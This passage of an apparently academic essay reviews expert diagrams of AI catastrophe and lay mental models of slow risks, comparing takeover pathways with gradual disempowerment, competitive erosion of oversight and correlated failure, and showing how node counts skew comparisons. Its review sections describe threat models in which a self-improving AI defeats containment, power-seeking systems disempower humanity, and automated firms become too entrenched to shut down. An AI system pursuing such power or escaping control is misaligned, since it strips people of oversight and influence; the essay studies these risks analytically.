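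If ten failures at once are only ten times as bad as one, the shared system is clearly better. It remains better until ten simultaneous failures are about 96 times as bad as one, assuming that smaller groups of failures do no extra harm. Ten hospitals failing together might exceed that limit, whereas failures in different years might not, because patients could go elsewhere. An irreversible catastrophe would almost certainly exceed it.

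The outcome node therefore needs an arrow from the number of institutions that fail together. If the outcome depended only on each institution's own chance of failure, the shared system would look better no matter how bad a joint failure was.

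## Which pathways do existing diagrams of AI catastrophe show?

Researchers have been drawing diagrams of AI catastrophe since at least 2016, mostly to estimate its probability or decide where to intervene. The most detailed ones show the steps from a misaligned AI system to a takeover. Broader ones include misuse and slower harms, but they show gradual disempowerment as a short chain, if at all, and usually treat competition as a cause of another risk. None has a branch for correlated failure.

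### Diagrams of takeover

The diagram in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) came closest to an expert influence diagram of AI catastrophe. Barrett and Baum designed it to help analysts estimate the risk and compare ways of reducing it. It covers one kind of scenario, in which a superintelligence, an AI system far more intelligent than people in every respect, takes control from humanity and causes a global catastrophe.

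Most of the diagram is a fault tree, which starts with an unwanted outcome and works back to the failures that could produce it. Under an AND gate every failure has to happen, while under an OR gate one is enough. Barrett and Baum added influence-diagram arrows from five decisions, such as setting up review boards for risky research, to the failures each might prevent. Near the top of the tree, six conditions must all hold:

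1. AI can reach superintelligence by repeatedly improving itself.
2. People build an AI system that can start this process.
3. Attempts to contain it fail.
4. Human attempts to give it safe goals fail.
5. It doesn't make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

If, for illustration, each of the six conditions had an independent 50% chance of holding, the chance of catastrophe would be about 1.6%. Adding a seventh condition could only lower that figure. But gradual disempowerment would need its own branch, joined to the top of the tree by an OR gate, rather than a place among the conditions for takeover, because it can happen without any AI system improving itself into a superintelligence. Adding that branch would raise the total. A fault tree that leaves out a route to catastrophe therefore understates the risk, however carefully analysts estimate the rest.

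Every node in the tree is either true or false. Four nodes concern a slow takeoff, in which the AI system improves gradually and people have time to respond, but this path leads to the same seizure of control as a fast takeoff. The tree reduces the feedback loop of self-improvement to single nodes, such as one for an AI system rapidly developing smarter software.

Barrett and Baum labelled a gate "AND/OR?" because they didn't know whether safe goals would require precautions both before and during takeoff, or whether either set would be enough. Suppose each set has an independent 30% chance of failing. The overall chance of failure is then 9% if either set is enough, but 51% if both are necessary. An expert diagram could use the same label wherever specialists agree on the causes but not on how they combine.

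The tree's endpoint is a bigger obstacle to adding slow risks. Barrett and Baum assume for their model, without endorsing the view, that humanity's loss of control over its own destiny isn't inherently catastrophic. On that assumption, a future in which people lived comfortably but permanently lost their influence wouldn't count as a catastrophe, even if the tree had a branch leading to it.

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) examines a shorter chain of six premises. The first two are that, by 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that pursue goals, and there will be strong incentives to do so. The third is that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. The last three are that some misaligned systems will seek power, that they will disempower all of humanity, and that this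 will be an existential catastrophe. In May 2022, Carlsmith put the probability of such a catastrophe above 10%.

The Modelling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project turned this argument into an interactive influence diagram with about 150 parts, meant to help people who disagree about AI risk find the assumptions that divide them. Users enter a probability for each step, and the model calculates the chance that every step holds. With estimates from people who reviewed Carlsmith's report, the median chance of catastrophe is about 9%, but individual results vary greatly. The model has no result for a few reviewers, who were reluctant to accept how Carlsmith divided up the problem.

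Carlsmith's endpoint includes disempowerment, but only through AI systems that seek power. Someone who is certain that no AI system will seek power must put the chance of this catastrophe at zero, even if they expect people to hand over their influence voluntarily. The premises also treat matters of degree as yes-or-no questions. Incentives to build AI can be weak, moderate or strong, but a user can only estimate the chance that they will be "strong".

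### Diagrams with several pathways

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* has separate pathways for sudden and gradual loss of control, as well as pathways for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. To show where people could intervene, it outlines each pathway as a hazard, event and consequence, then gives a flowchart of one example scenario.

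In the outline for sudden loss of control, a superintelligent AI system creates bioweapons and builds drones, leading to human extinction. The flowchart follows a work of fiction. According to the paper, arguments for this scenario usually don't specify the physical steps, so the pathway's vivid detail doesn't mean the evidence for it is stronger.

Some of the other risks fit the "event" slot poorly. For environmental damage, the outline lists growing use of carbon-intensive energy as the event, although the paper explains that no single event triggers the harm. For geopolitical conflict, it says almost anything could be the trigger. Anyone filling in the same three slots for a slow process has to invent a turning point or call a trend an event.

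The paper's historical comparison for gradual loss of control is the 2010 Flash Crash, when US share prices plunged and rebounded in less than half an hour as trading algorithms reacted to one another. The switch to automated trading had taken years. Both the slow change and the sudden result would be easier to show with a level node for the share of automated trading and an arrow from it to an event node for the crash.

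*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* covers slow loss of influence better. It has one written chain of events for catastrophes and another for permanent disempowerment that doesn't begin with a disaster. In the second, people hand important decisions to AI systems, lose meaningful agency, and then have no realistic way to regain it.

The catastrophe chain can start with misalignment, misuse, careless organisations or competition. This breadth avoids favouring one of them, but it leaves out how competition weakens safeguards. The article warns that dependence on shared models could make failures correlated, yet neither chain has a step for a shared cause. Neither chain has an arrow back to an earlier step. Kasirzadeh called in 2024 for risk models that could represent harms accumulating and compounding over time, which would need such arrows or time slices.

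### A map with shared causes

In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) drew a map to show that AI could make existential catastrophe more likely even if nobody builds a human-level system. The map runs from current and near-term AI on the left, through its effects on society, to six sources of existential risk on the right. Unaligned human-level AI is only one of the six. The others are nuclear weapons, biological threats, environmental damage, natural disasters and stable repressive regimes.

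The map shows how one cause can affect several branches. A node for relations between states has arrows to unaligned AI, nuclear weapons and biological risk. It also has an arrow to the diversion of resources, which could weaken humanity's response to any of the dangers. The colour of each arrow shows the mechanism, such as an arms race that could lead developers to cut corners on safety, or a war between great powers that could lead to the use of nuclear weapons.

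Misuse appears as arrows, without a branch of its own. One arrow runs from AI directly to biological risk, because malicious people might use AI to design pathogens, and another runs to social media, because they might use it to spread disinformation. The closest thing to gradual disempowerment is the route from AI surveillance to a stable repressive regime. It shows citizens losing power to the state, but it doesn't show the state coming to depend less on people.

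Most of the middle nodes, such as relations between states or between states and citizens, describe conditions that change by degrees. But the map doesn't show which direction of change is dangerous, so readers have to learn from the text that worse relations between states raise the risk. The text also describes a vicious circle in which polarisation spreads misinformation and hostile groups exploit it. The map doesn't show this loop, because its arrows only run from AI towards the risks.

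### Sorting harms by who is responsible

In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) used a decision tree to sort every possible large-scale harm from AI into six types. They hoped this would reveal neglected risks and useful policies. The tree has five yes-or-no questions about the people who made the technology: whether one group is mainly accountable, whether it expected a major impact, whether it expected harm, whether it intended harm, and whether it was acting for a state.

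The tree is exhaustive because each question divides all the remaining cases in two. But Critch and Russell point out that an exhaustive classification isn't necessarily useful. For example, sorting disasters by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would cover every case but be uninformative.

Harms for which no one group is mainly accountable go into a type called "diffusion of responsibility". Gradual disempowerment would usually belong there, as would much of the erosion of oversight by competition. Sorting by responsibility would also separate correlated failures that a diagram of causes would put together. If one company's update disabled ten hospitals, the company would be accountable and the harm might count as "worse than expected". But the same hospitals could also fail because ten companies' models shared a blind spot, and then no single company would be to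 blame.

Critch and Russell's stories contain feedback loops that their tree can't show. In one, employers use an algorithm to predict which applicants are likely to face arrest. Rejected applicants struggle to find work, and some steal to meet basic needs. Police use the same algorithm to choose suspects. They arrest more unemployed people, which gives the algorithm more evidence that such people are likely to be arrested. The loop also has a shared cause, since employers and police depend on the same predictions.

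Another story follows a "production web" of fully automated companies. Competing firms replace managers and then other workers with software, because those that keep humans can't match their rivals' prices. Living standards rise at first. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another until they can operate without human input. By the time people agree that the companies are harming them, society depends on the companies too much to shut them down easily. An accompanying figure shows industries supplying one another in a closed loop. A causal diagram would need different arrows, for instance from automation to competitive pressure and back.

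### How many nodes does each pathway get?

The table counts each cause, event or outcome that these works name in their text or outlines. It excludes decisions and counts repeated blocks once. A node belongs under a pathway only if no other pathway shares it. The diffuse pathways are gradual disempowerment, competitive erosion of oversight and correlated failure. The entries for Critch and Russell are the six types of harm, which are categories rather than causes.

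| Source | Endpoint | Misalignment or accident | Misuse | Diffuse pathways | Shared or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and Baum | Global catastrophe caused by superintelligence | 42 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Carlsmith | Humanity disempowered by AI that seeks power | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Critch and Russell | Harm to a whole society | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen | Loss of humanity's long-term potential | 1 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
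| *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* | A different harm for each pathway | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* | Extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment | 0 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

Of the eight entries for diffuse pathways, seven belong to gradual disempowerment and the other is Critch and Russell's broad category for diffusion of responsibility. No entry belongs to correlated failure alone. The count for Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen is zero, although their map includes rivalry between states, which counts as shared because it affects several risks.

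The counts also depend on how the researchers drew each diagram. Barrett and Baum's tree has 43 nodes: nine in its top three layers, 12 for ways of building a self-improving AI system, 12 for failures to contain it, and ten for failures to make its goals safe. The last ten include blocks that the tree repeats. Writing out every repeat would turn those ten nodes into 48 and raise the total to 81 without adding any new ideas about AI.

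### Why the slower pathways go missing

Some researchers deliberately leave slow risks out of their diagrams. Convergence Analysis, a research group, published general diagrams of existential risk that start with the development of dangerous information, follow its spread and use to a harmful event, and end with the collapse of civilisation and then an existential catastrophe. The group says in the accompanying post that it didn't design the diagrams for slow catastrophes, feedback loops or interactions between risks, but the diagrams themselves don't include this caveat.

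The names a diagram gives to risks can also narrow what it covers. One high-level map of the transition to advanced AI replaces "accident risk" with "AI takeover" and "misuse risk" with "human-caused catastrophe". It splits "systemic risk" into several parts, mainly about long-term lock-in, where the world becomes stuck on a course it can't change. The map can therefore show a permanent loss of human influence. But not every accident is a takeover, and lock-in describes an outcome rather than the competition or dependence that led to it.

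*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), an economic analysis of AI scenarios, recommends much more spending on alignment research and similarly concludes that society must solve the alignment problem before AI takes over. That advice makes sense for a takeover but gives no deadline for cases where humans lose influence without a takeover.

Correlated failure may be missing partly because researchers often assess one AI system at a time. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method from the nuclear and aerospace industries for AI developers, evaluators and regulators. It describes how to map pathways for a particular system rather than providing one fixed diagram of catastrophe. An assessor starts with features such as the system's capabilities and knowledge, traces how these could harm society, and puts each risk in a broad band for likelihood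 and severity.

Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that failures can cascade and that AI systems can interact in unexpected ways. They also warn that an ordinary fault tree may be insufficient, because an AI system can fail in ways nobody put in the tree. An assessor using their method could identify the danger of a faulty model that many institutions use if they asked who relied on it, but separate assessments of different models could miss a blind spot the models share.

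### Could researchers use these diagrams in interviews?

These diagrams were meant for analysts, developers and policymakers, not for coders comparing them with what members of the public say. Even analysts can find such work hard to apply. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that existing analyses of AI catastrophe are hard to use directly for choosing which safeguards to prioritise or how much risk to accept.

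Barrett and Baum's tree would need the most rewriting, although it is the closest in form to an expert influence diagram. If a respondent says, "It'll keep making itself smarter until we can't stop it," a coder couldn't match the first half to a node without guessing the speed, because the tree has separate nodes for fast and slow takeoff. The second half could mean that containment failed or that nobody tried it. Coders would need broader nodes in ordinary language, or interviewers would need to ask a follow-up question.

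The tree also has five catch-all nodes, such as "other seed AI" and "other failure", which help analysts make a fault tree complete. In an interview study, almost any remark about AI going wrong could match one of them, so a match wouldn't show what the respondent knew. Researchers would have to remove the catch-alls or leave them out of the coverage score.

Decisions that members of the public can make would have to replace the existing ones, such as confining an AI system or setting up review boards. Critch and Russell's tree has a different problem, because its six types are alternatives. Someone who mentioned only one type could understand that type perfectly, so the share of types mentioned would be a poor measure of knowledge.

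Researchers would also have to ask more experts to review the structure. Barrett and Baum based theirs on published work about superintelligence. That was reasonable for their purpose, but lay respondents would get little credit under it for knowing about competition, dependence or shared failures. The experts could also record where they disagree, as Longterm Wiki sets out to do. The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute launched this site in 2025. It combines interactive causal diagrams with notes on uncertainty and on the questions that people with different worldviews disagree about.

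## How do lay people understand slow and diffuse risks?

Climate change, damage to ecosystems and antibiotic resistance resemble the slower AI risks in that many people contribute to them, the harm builds up over years, and no single decision causes it. Studies of these hazards suggest that people can recognise a slow risk and worry about it without understanding how it develops. Surveys about AI have mostly measured how worried people are or how likely they think the risks are, so they provide little evidence of how people think those risks develop.

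### Climate change and accumulation

In 1994, Ann Bostrom and colleagues published an interview study of mental models of climate change. Daniel Read and colleagues followed with a written survey, which produced a larger and more standardised set of answers, as Lazo, Kinnell and colleagues note in *Expert and Lay Mental Models of Ecosystems* (1999).

Interviews like these can show which causes people know about. *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change* (Sterman and Booth Sweeney, 2007) tested whether people understand how a quantity accumulates, which is more basic. It found that adults' mental models of climate change "violate conservation of matter", as its subtitle puts it.

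Carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere as water does in a bath when the tap runs faster than the drain. In an invented example, 10 units enter the atmosphere each year and 5 leave. Cutting emissions to 8 slows the yearly rise from 5 units to 3, but the total keeps rising until emissions fall to 5. Anyone who expects it to level off sooner is in effect assuming that some of the gas vanishes.

*Risk Communication on Climate* (Sterman, 2008) reports that graduate students at MIT had a poor understanding of accumulation, so lack of schooling can't explain the mistake. According to MIT News, even highly educated people underestimated how far emissions must fall to limit the risk of severe climate change.

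People could make the same mistake about AI. Suppose a hospital's staff lose 6 points of skill a year because AI does more of their work, and regain 2 points through training. If the hospital doubles the benefit of training to 4 points, the staff still lose a net 2 points a year. Someone who confuses the amount with the rate might hear that the benefit of training has doubled and conclude that the staff are recovering their skill. The climate experiments don't show that people would reason this way about AI, but a question with the same structure would be easy to write.

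Reinforcing feedback makes slow risks even harder to judge because the losses speed up. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) cites experiments in which people underestimated exponential growth, including educated people who knew about this bias. The paper uses the bias to explain why forecasts of runaway AI progress feel unrealistic. The same bias should also affect how people judge gradual disempowerment. In the earlier example of economic and political influence, someone who extended the first period's fall in a straight line would expect only about a third of the shortfall that the loop produces after 24 periods.

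### Ecosystems

A single physicist drew Bostrom's radon diagram, and other experts agreed with it. Lazo and colleagues couldn't do the same for ecosystems, because ecologists disagreed about how to describe an ecosystem. They began with a discussion among five professors and turned the professors' terms into cards. Six ecologists then each arranged the cards into a map, and could add or remove cards. The expert model included a concept if it appeared in at least half of the maps.

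The resulting model divided an ecosystem into living parts, from whole communities down to single organisms, and non-living parts, including air, water, rock and soil. The ecologists also thought processes such as the cycling of nutrients and energy were essential, but the model left them out because each would have needed its own arrangement of the parts. Lazo and colleagues acknowledge that the diagram is static while ecosystems are not, and suggest that it may be crucial to show processes more explicitly.

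They also interviewed 32 residents of central Pennsylvania for 45 minutes to two hours each. They built the lay model from the first nine interviews. It contained living things, soil, air and water, and the relationships among them, and it covered much the same topics as the experts' model in less detail. Unlike the radon interviews, these revealed no specific false beliefs.

People lacked an account of how the parts affect one another. Twenty-three of the 32 used a word such as "connected" or "interrelated", but only six mentioned processes. Lazo and colleagues found that experts could generally say which elements were related, how and why, while lay people could say only that they were related.

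The interview method may account for some of this gap. Because people found processes hard to talk about, Lazo and colleagues asked them to list the parts of an ecosystem and sort them into groups, so a person who understood nutrient cycling had little reason to mention it. Even so, interviews about gradual disempowerment could run into the same problem. Someone could correctly say that the economy, culture and the state are "all connected" without having any idea how losing wages might lead to losing political influence.

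### Antibiotic resistance

Antibiotic resistance develops when bacteria change so that antibiotics no longer work on them. *How Dutch orthopedic healthcare professionals perceive antibiotic resistance* (Vonken, de Bruijn and colleagues, 2025) examines what people who work in bone and joint surgery believe about it. Surgeons in this field often implant artificial joints and rely on antibiotics to prevent infection, so resistance could be disastrous for their patients.

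The expert model started from two public-health websites. Three experts then improved it, one each in hospital infection control, orthopaedic infections and ways of curbing resistance. The model listed causes, consequences and actions, and all three called it a good representation.

Vonken and colleagues replaced the usual interviews with an open questionnaire to take up less of busy staff's time, and 12 people answered it in late 2022. Most of the causes they named involved health workers, hospitals or patients, such as poor hygiene or inappropriate prescribing. Compared with the expert model and earlier studies, their answers lacked three causes: patients' demand for antibiotics, self-medication and advertising by drug companies.

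Fifty-five people answered a structured questionnaire in 2023, though not all finished it. They rated each cause's impact, each consequence's likelihood and each action's effectiveness from 1 to 7. The table shows some of the medians.

| Item | What respondents rated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic use in other countries and sectors | Impact as a cause | 6 |
| Prescribing too much or for too long | Impact as a cause | 6 |
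| Hygiene | Impact as a cause | 3 |
| Higher care costs | Likelihood, as a consequence for health workers | 6 |
| Closing wards | Likelihood, as a consequence for health workers | 2.5 |
| Awareness among prescribers and patients | Effectiveness as an action | 6 |
| Advice from infection experts | Effectiveness as an action | 6 |
| Not operating on high-risk groups | Effectiveness as an action | 3 |

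Vonken and colleagues conclude that respondents saw the causes as mostly external, the consequences as abstract and the most effective actions as ones for other people to take. The ratings only partly support the conclusion about causes, because overprescribing, which health workers do themselves, had the same median rating as antibiotic use elsewhere. When asked whether they or their organisation could carry out an action they thought effective, respondents were confident that they could in 61% of answers. Vonken and colleagues suggest that respondents may believe in collective action but see their own part as "a drop in the ocean".

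Small changes in wording also affected the answers. The median likelihood rating was 5 when the questionnaire described the consequences as happening to health workers, and 4 when it described them as happening to patients. A survey about AI could get different answers depending on whether it asked about "you", "workers" or "humanity".

These respondents are an imperfect stand-in for the public. All of them worked in or around health care, and six of the 12 in the open round considered themselves experts on resistance, as did 14 of the 55 in the structured round. People who cared about the problem were probably more likely to take part. The public might also place the blame differently, because doctors and patients see different causes as external. Vonken and colleagues cite research in which the public held health professionals responsible.

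The study also measured how important people thought each item was, but not how they thought one item led to another. Someone could give "antibiotic use in farming" a 6 without knowing how resistant bacteria get from a farm to a hospital.

### Drawing and reading causal diagrams

Researchers can find out which causes people connect by asking them to draw the connections. *Evaluating the Application of the Mental Model Mapping Tool (M-Tool)* tried this with Tanzanian fishers on Lake Victoria, where the stock of Nile perch has been declining and people disagree about why. In interviews, 30 fishers, most with only primary education, answered questions about the causes. They then built a map on a screen, choosing from 15 pictures of possible causes and joining them with arrows whose width showed the strength of each influence.

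The maps were similar in content to the models that researchers derived from the interviews, but more complex. Interviews may therefore miss links that people would recognise if shown pictures. But the interviews lasted less than nine minutes on average, and the pictures could have suggested causes that a fisher would not otherwise have considered. In a second study with 185 fishers, those with more education tended to draw more complex maps, though a complex map isn't necessarily an accurate one.

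The fisher studies tested only drawing a map, which is a different skill from reading one that experts drew. Someone who could draw a good map of their own beliefs might still misread a diagram with time slices. This matters more for the coders and message designers who have to use the expert diagram than for the public, who rarely see it.

### Do people start from takeover stories?

Experts often assume that the public gets its ideas about AI from films. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study, one participant said that stories about superintelligence are vivid and easy to tell but don't necessarily describe the greatest risk. When *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one answered that people think it "stems from rogue AI, and not slow structural harms to society". Surveys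 of the public only partly support these experts' impressions.

*From tools to thieves* (2025) collected the metaphors Americans use for AI, such as "AI is a friend" and "AI is a library", and found that they generally portrayed AI as warm and competent. But the question was about AI in general, and someone who calls AI a friend might give a much darker answer to a question about catastrophe.

People's specific fears about AI are often about slower or more familiar harms. Trippenbach and colleagues describe a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. People ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem, but 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Trippenbach and colleagues also report that internet searches for "AI extinction" have stayed extremely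 low despite prominent warnings from scientists and company heads.

In various polls, about 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, and roughly the same share are concerned about its effects on jobs and relationships. People seem willing to call almost any serious AI risk concerning once a pollster names it, so these polls don't show which risk they would have thought of first.

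Many people also expect AI to harm workers in general more than themselves. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, an overview of polls, finds that people generally expect AI to raise unemployment, but most in North America and Europe don't expect it to replace them in the next few years. The Dutch health workers likewise placed many of the causes of antibiotic resistance elsewhere.

Some people already think about who gains power or money from AI. In a survey of more than 1,400 Californians reported by Futurism, 59% thought AI would "most likely benefit the wealthiest households and corporations". That belief is close to the critics' version of gradual disempowerment, in which a few people end up in charge. But the respondents' biggest worry was deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings made with AI), each of which is a discrete, identifiable incident.

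### Which messages move people to act?

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 people in the United States. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set. The researchers wanted to find out what would make people take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

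Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about existential risk came last overall. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Campaign organisations co-wrote the study, which argues that campaigners should focus on everyday concerns. Two of its four authors worked at the Seismic Foundation, one at Blue State and one at the Centre for Future Generations. Respondents had to choose between messages, so they could not rate everything highly, but the researchers still chose the three messages that represented each theme, and a single message could change a theme's score a lot. A message about AI being "a good therapist" until it made the speaker doubt reality lowered the score for the whole mental health theme.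 Without it, the theme would have scored about zero, meaning that people chose its messages as best and worst almost equally often.

The result also doesn't show that people prefer slow risks to sudden ones, because inequality is a slow and diffuse harm and it did poorly too. Jobs and children may have done well because people could picture the harm happening to themselves or their families. Gradual disempowerment wasn't one of the six themes, so the test can't show how people would respond to it.

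Participants in Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups cared deeply about jobs, but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Someone can therefore rank job loss as the most compelling AI risk and still think of it as a private problem. This offers a clue about causal beliefs, because retraining is sensible if AI threatens one person's job but would help much less if employers everywhere were coming to need fewer people.

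### How likely do people think AI catastrophe is?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, separately measured several judgements that a single question about concern would combine. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British. Some participants read five news items about existential threats from AI, others read about its immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read none.

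The first experiment asked people how likely AI was to cause a problem "or be capable of causing" it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this wording could mix up likelihood and impact, so later experiments asked how likely the problem was to occur within the next ten years and how significant its impact would be if it did.

In the third experiment, 4,800 Americans rated existential risks as less likely than immediate ones and thought AI less capable of causing them. They gave the two kinds of risk similar scores for impact, perhaps partly because a scale from 1 to 10 leaves little room to show that extinction would be far worse than biased hiring.

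News about existential threats raised people's belief that AI could cause such a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It didn't consistently lower their concern about immediate harms. Li and colleagues raised, but didn't test, the worry that vivid catastrophes crowd out slower harms, and this result is some evidence against it. But reading five news items once is much weaker exposure than years of films and headlines. The immediate harms in the experiments, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, were also already familiar to people, and a slow path to catastrophe might be easier to overlook.

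In *Misalignments in AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts to each rate 15 of 71 possible effects of AI. The experts thought it much less likely than the public did that AI would destroy humanity, escape human control or make people lonely. Loneliness would usually be a gradual harm, so the two groups disagreed about some slow risks as well as about takeover.

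Both studies asked only about the next ten years, so they could understate how many people expect gradual disempowerment. Someone who expects people to lose most of their political influence by 2060 could reasonably say that it won't happen within ten years.

Other questions combine sudden and gradual outcomes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted one from a survey of AI researchers, which asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer from 1,321 researchers was 5%. Among the audience at a public Harvard event on the subject, the median beforehand was between 40% and 60%. People who attend such an event aren't typical, and the Harvard version changed the wording slightly. Even with a representative sample, the question wouldn't separate the two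 scenarios, because a person who imagines killer robots and a person who imagines humanity slowly becoming irrelevant could both answer 50%.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, used a still broader phrase, "significant harm to humanity", which would cover mass unemployment, a pandemic from an engineered virus and a takeover. It found that two-thirds of US adults thought there was at least a 61% chance of advanced AI causing such harm if companies developed it without proper safeguards.

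In a YouGov poll for Yahoo, 61% of 1,770 US adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence", according to Android Central. Anyone who believes this should find a superintelligent takeover implausible, but they could still expect competition to weaken safeguards, or many hospitals to fail because they share a faulty system.

None of these surveys and experiments presented one group with a sudden takeover and another with a gradual loss of influence, so they can't show which people find more likely or more worrying. All but the Harvard study also predate the AI incidents and training pauses of 2026, which may have changed people's views.

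### Worry, likelihood and causes

How much people worry about something is only loosely related to how likely they think it is. In Brauner and colleagues' survey of the German public, the correlation between how likely people thought the effects of AI were and how risky they found them was 0.21, so differences in one accounted for less than 5% of the differences in the other. A poll that finds widespread concern about AI takeover therefore doesn't show that people expect it.

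Causal understanding differs from both concern and perceived likelihood. A nurse might worry a great deal about AI in her hospital but think it unlikely that hospitals will stop needing nurses within ten years. She might also be able to explain how relying on AI would leave her colleagues unable to work without it. A poll would record her high concern and her low estimate of likelihood, but not her explanation.

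An experiment in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) deals more directly with gradual disempowerment. One group read about the benefits of using AI for tasks such as welfare and tax decisions. Another read the same text with an added paragraph on the risk that relying too much on AI would erode the state's own capacity. The comparison tests whether learning about this risk changes people's sense of control, trust in government and willingness to delegate to AI. Because the added paragraph explains how the risk arises, the experiment can't show whether people would have thought of it themselves.

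Open interviews are better suited to studying how lay people understand these risks. Brauner and colleagues summarise a 2024 study by Jensen and colleagues, who interviewed 25 members of the US public and 20 AI experts. Participants' concerns included profit-driven development and growing inequality, and both groups wanted human oversight in high-stakes settings such as health care. These answers touch on competition and oversight without mentioning a takeover. But saying that companies care only about profit names a cause without explaining how it weakens oversight. An explanation would be that one company's early release makes its rivals cut their tests.

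The same distinction applies to job loss, probably the slow AI risk people know best. The polls show that many people expect AI to destroy jobs, but they didn't measure whether people think losing work would also reduce their political influence.

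## How could the expert diagram tilt comparisons toward sudden takeover?

Open interviews could show whether people connect losing work with losing political influence. But researchers would still compare the answers with an expert diagram, and whether an answer looks well informed can depend on which diagram they use.

### What counts as bias

Diagram bias is a change in the comparison between lay people and experts caused only by how researchers draw the expert diagram. If the same experts approve two drawings as fair summaries of what they know, and coders score the same interviews against both, any difference in the results comes from the drawing.

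Experts can judge takeover more likely than gradual disempowerment without biasing the diagram. They can express that judgement in the nodes' probabilities, and a path with two nodes can be more probable than a path with 20. Consulting only takeover specialists would be a different mistake, because another panel would bring different knowledge.

The case is harder when experts know more about one risk than the other. They might be able to describe 20 steps by which an AI system could seize control but only five by which people could gradually lose influence. A diagram with 20 nodes for one and five for the other would then accurately show what they know. But the experts could also summarise the 20 steps in ten nodes, which would change respondents' scores even though nobody's knowledge had changed.

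### Node counts

Suppose an expert diagram has 20 nodes for takeover and five for gradual risks. Ana mentions half of the takeover nodes and no others, so she covers 10 of the 25 nodes and scores 40%. Ben mentions four of the five gradual-risk nodes and nothing about takeover, so he scores 16%. The experts then redraw the diagram with ten nodes in each branch. If Ana and Ben still mention the same fractions of each branch, Ana covers five of the 20 nodes and scores 25%, while Ben covers eight and scores 40%.

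| | Takeover branch | Gradual branch | Overall, with 20 and 5 nodes | Overall, with 10 and 10 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 0% | 40% | 25% |
| Ben | 0% | 80% | 16% | 40% |

The overall score *S* is an average of the two branch scores, weighted by each branch's share of the nodes:

$$S=w\,s_T+(1-w)\,s_G$$

where *w* is the takeover branch's share, and *s*<sub>T</sub> and *s*<sub>G</sub> are the scores for the takeover and gradual branches. In the first drawing, *w* is 0.8. Even if Ben had mentioned every gradual node, he would have scored only 20%, half of Ana's score. The two would draw level if takeover had about 62% of the nodes. Their branch scores are the same in both drawings.

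The effect on overall scores follows from arithmetic, so it doesn't need an experiment. It is less clear how much experts with the same knowledge would differ in their drawings. *Eliciting Model Structures for Multivariate Probabilistic Risk Analysis* (2021) describes a workshop on Australian forest fires in which separate groups diagrammed the causes. One group focused on moisture and another on microclimate. The organisers attributed such differences partly to people's backgrounds, so the diagrams reflect differences in knowledge as well as in drawing.

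The way researchers question the experts can also affect the size of each branch. Experts tend to draw many more links when they consider every possible pair of factors than when they draw freehand. A takeover branch built pair by pair could therefore be bigger than a gradual branch drawn freehand, even if the experts knew both subjects equally well. Twenty factors make 190 pairs, so a team might be tempted to go through every pair for only one branch.

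In the extreme case, the expert diagram leaves out a pathway altogether. *Assessing what to address in science communication* (Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom, 2013) describes interviews about childhood vaccination in which people said that a vaccine protects the person who gets it but didn't mention herd immunity, the protection a community gains when most of its members are vaccinated. Researchers can notice a gap like this only if they are looking for the missing idea. If an AI diagram has no node for correlated failure, researchers won't count it as a gap when interviewees don't mention it.

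Experts who check a finished diagram may not notice the omission either. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people diagrams of why a car might fail to start, some with fewer branches than others. Both college students and experienced garage mechanics were quite insensitive to what was missing. Early British models of COVID-19 also left out something important, the agency staff who worked in several care homes. One of the modellers later said that plenty of people could have told the team about this if anyone had asked.

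### Interview prompts

Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2001) say in *Mental Models Interviews* that researchers must largely finish the expert diagram before they design the interview, because the diagram guides the choice of topics. The diagram has little influence on an opening request such as "Tell me about AI", but more on the later questions, which Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom use to cover exposure, effects and ways to reduce the risk.

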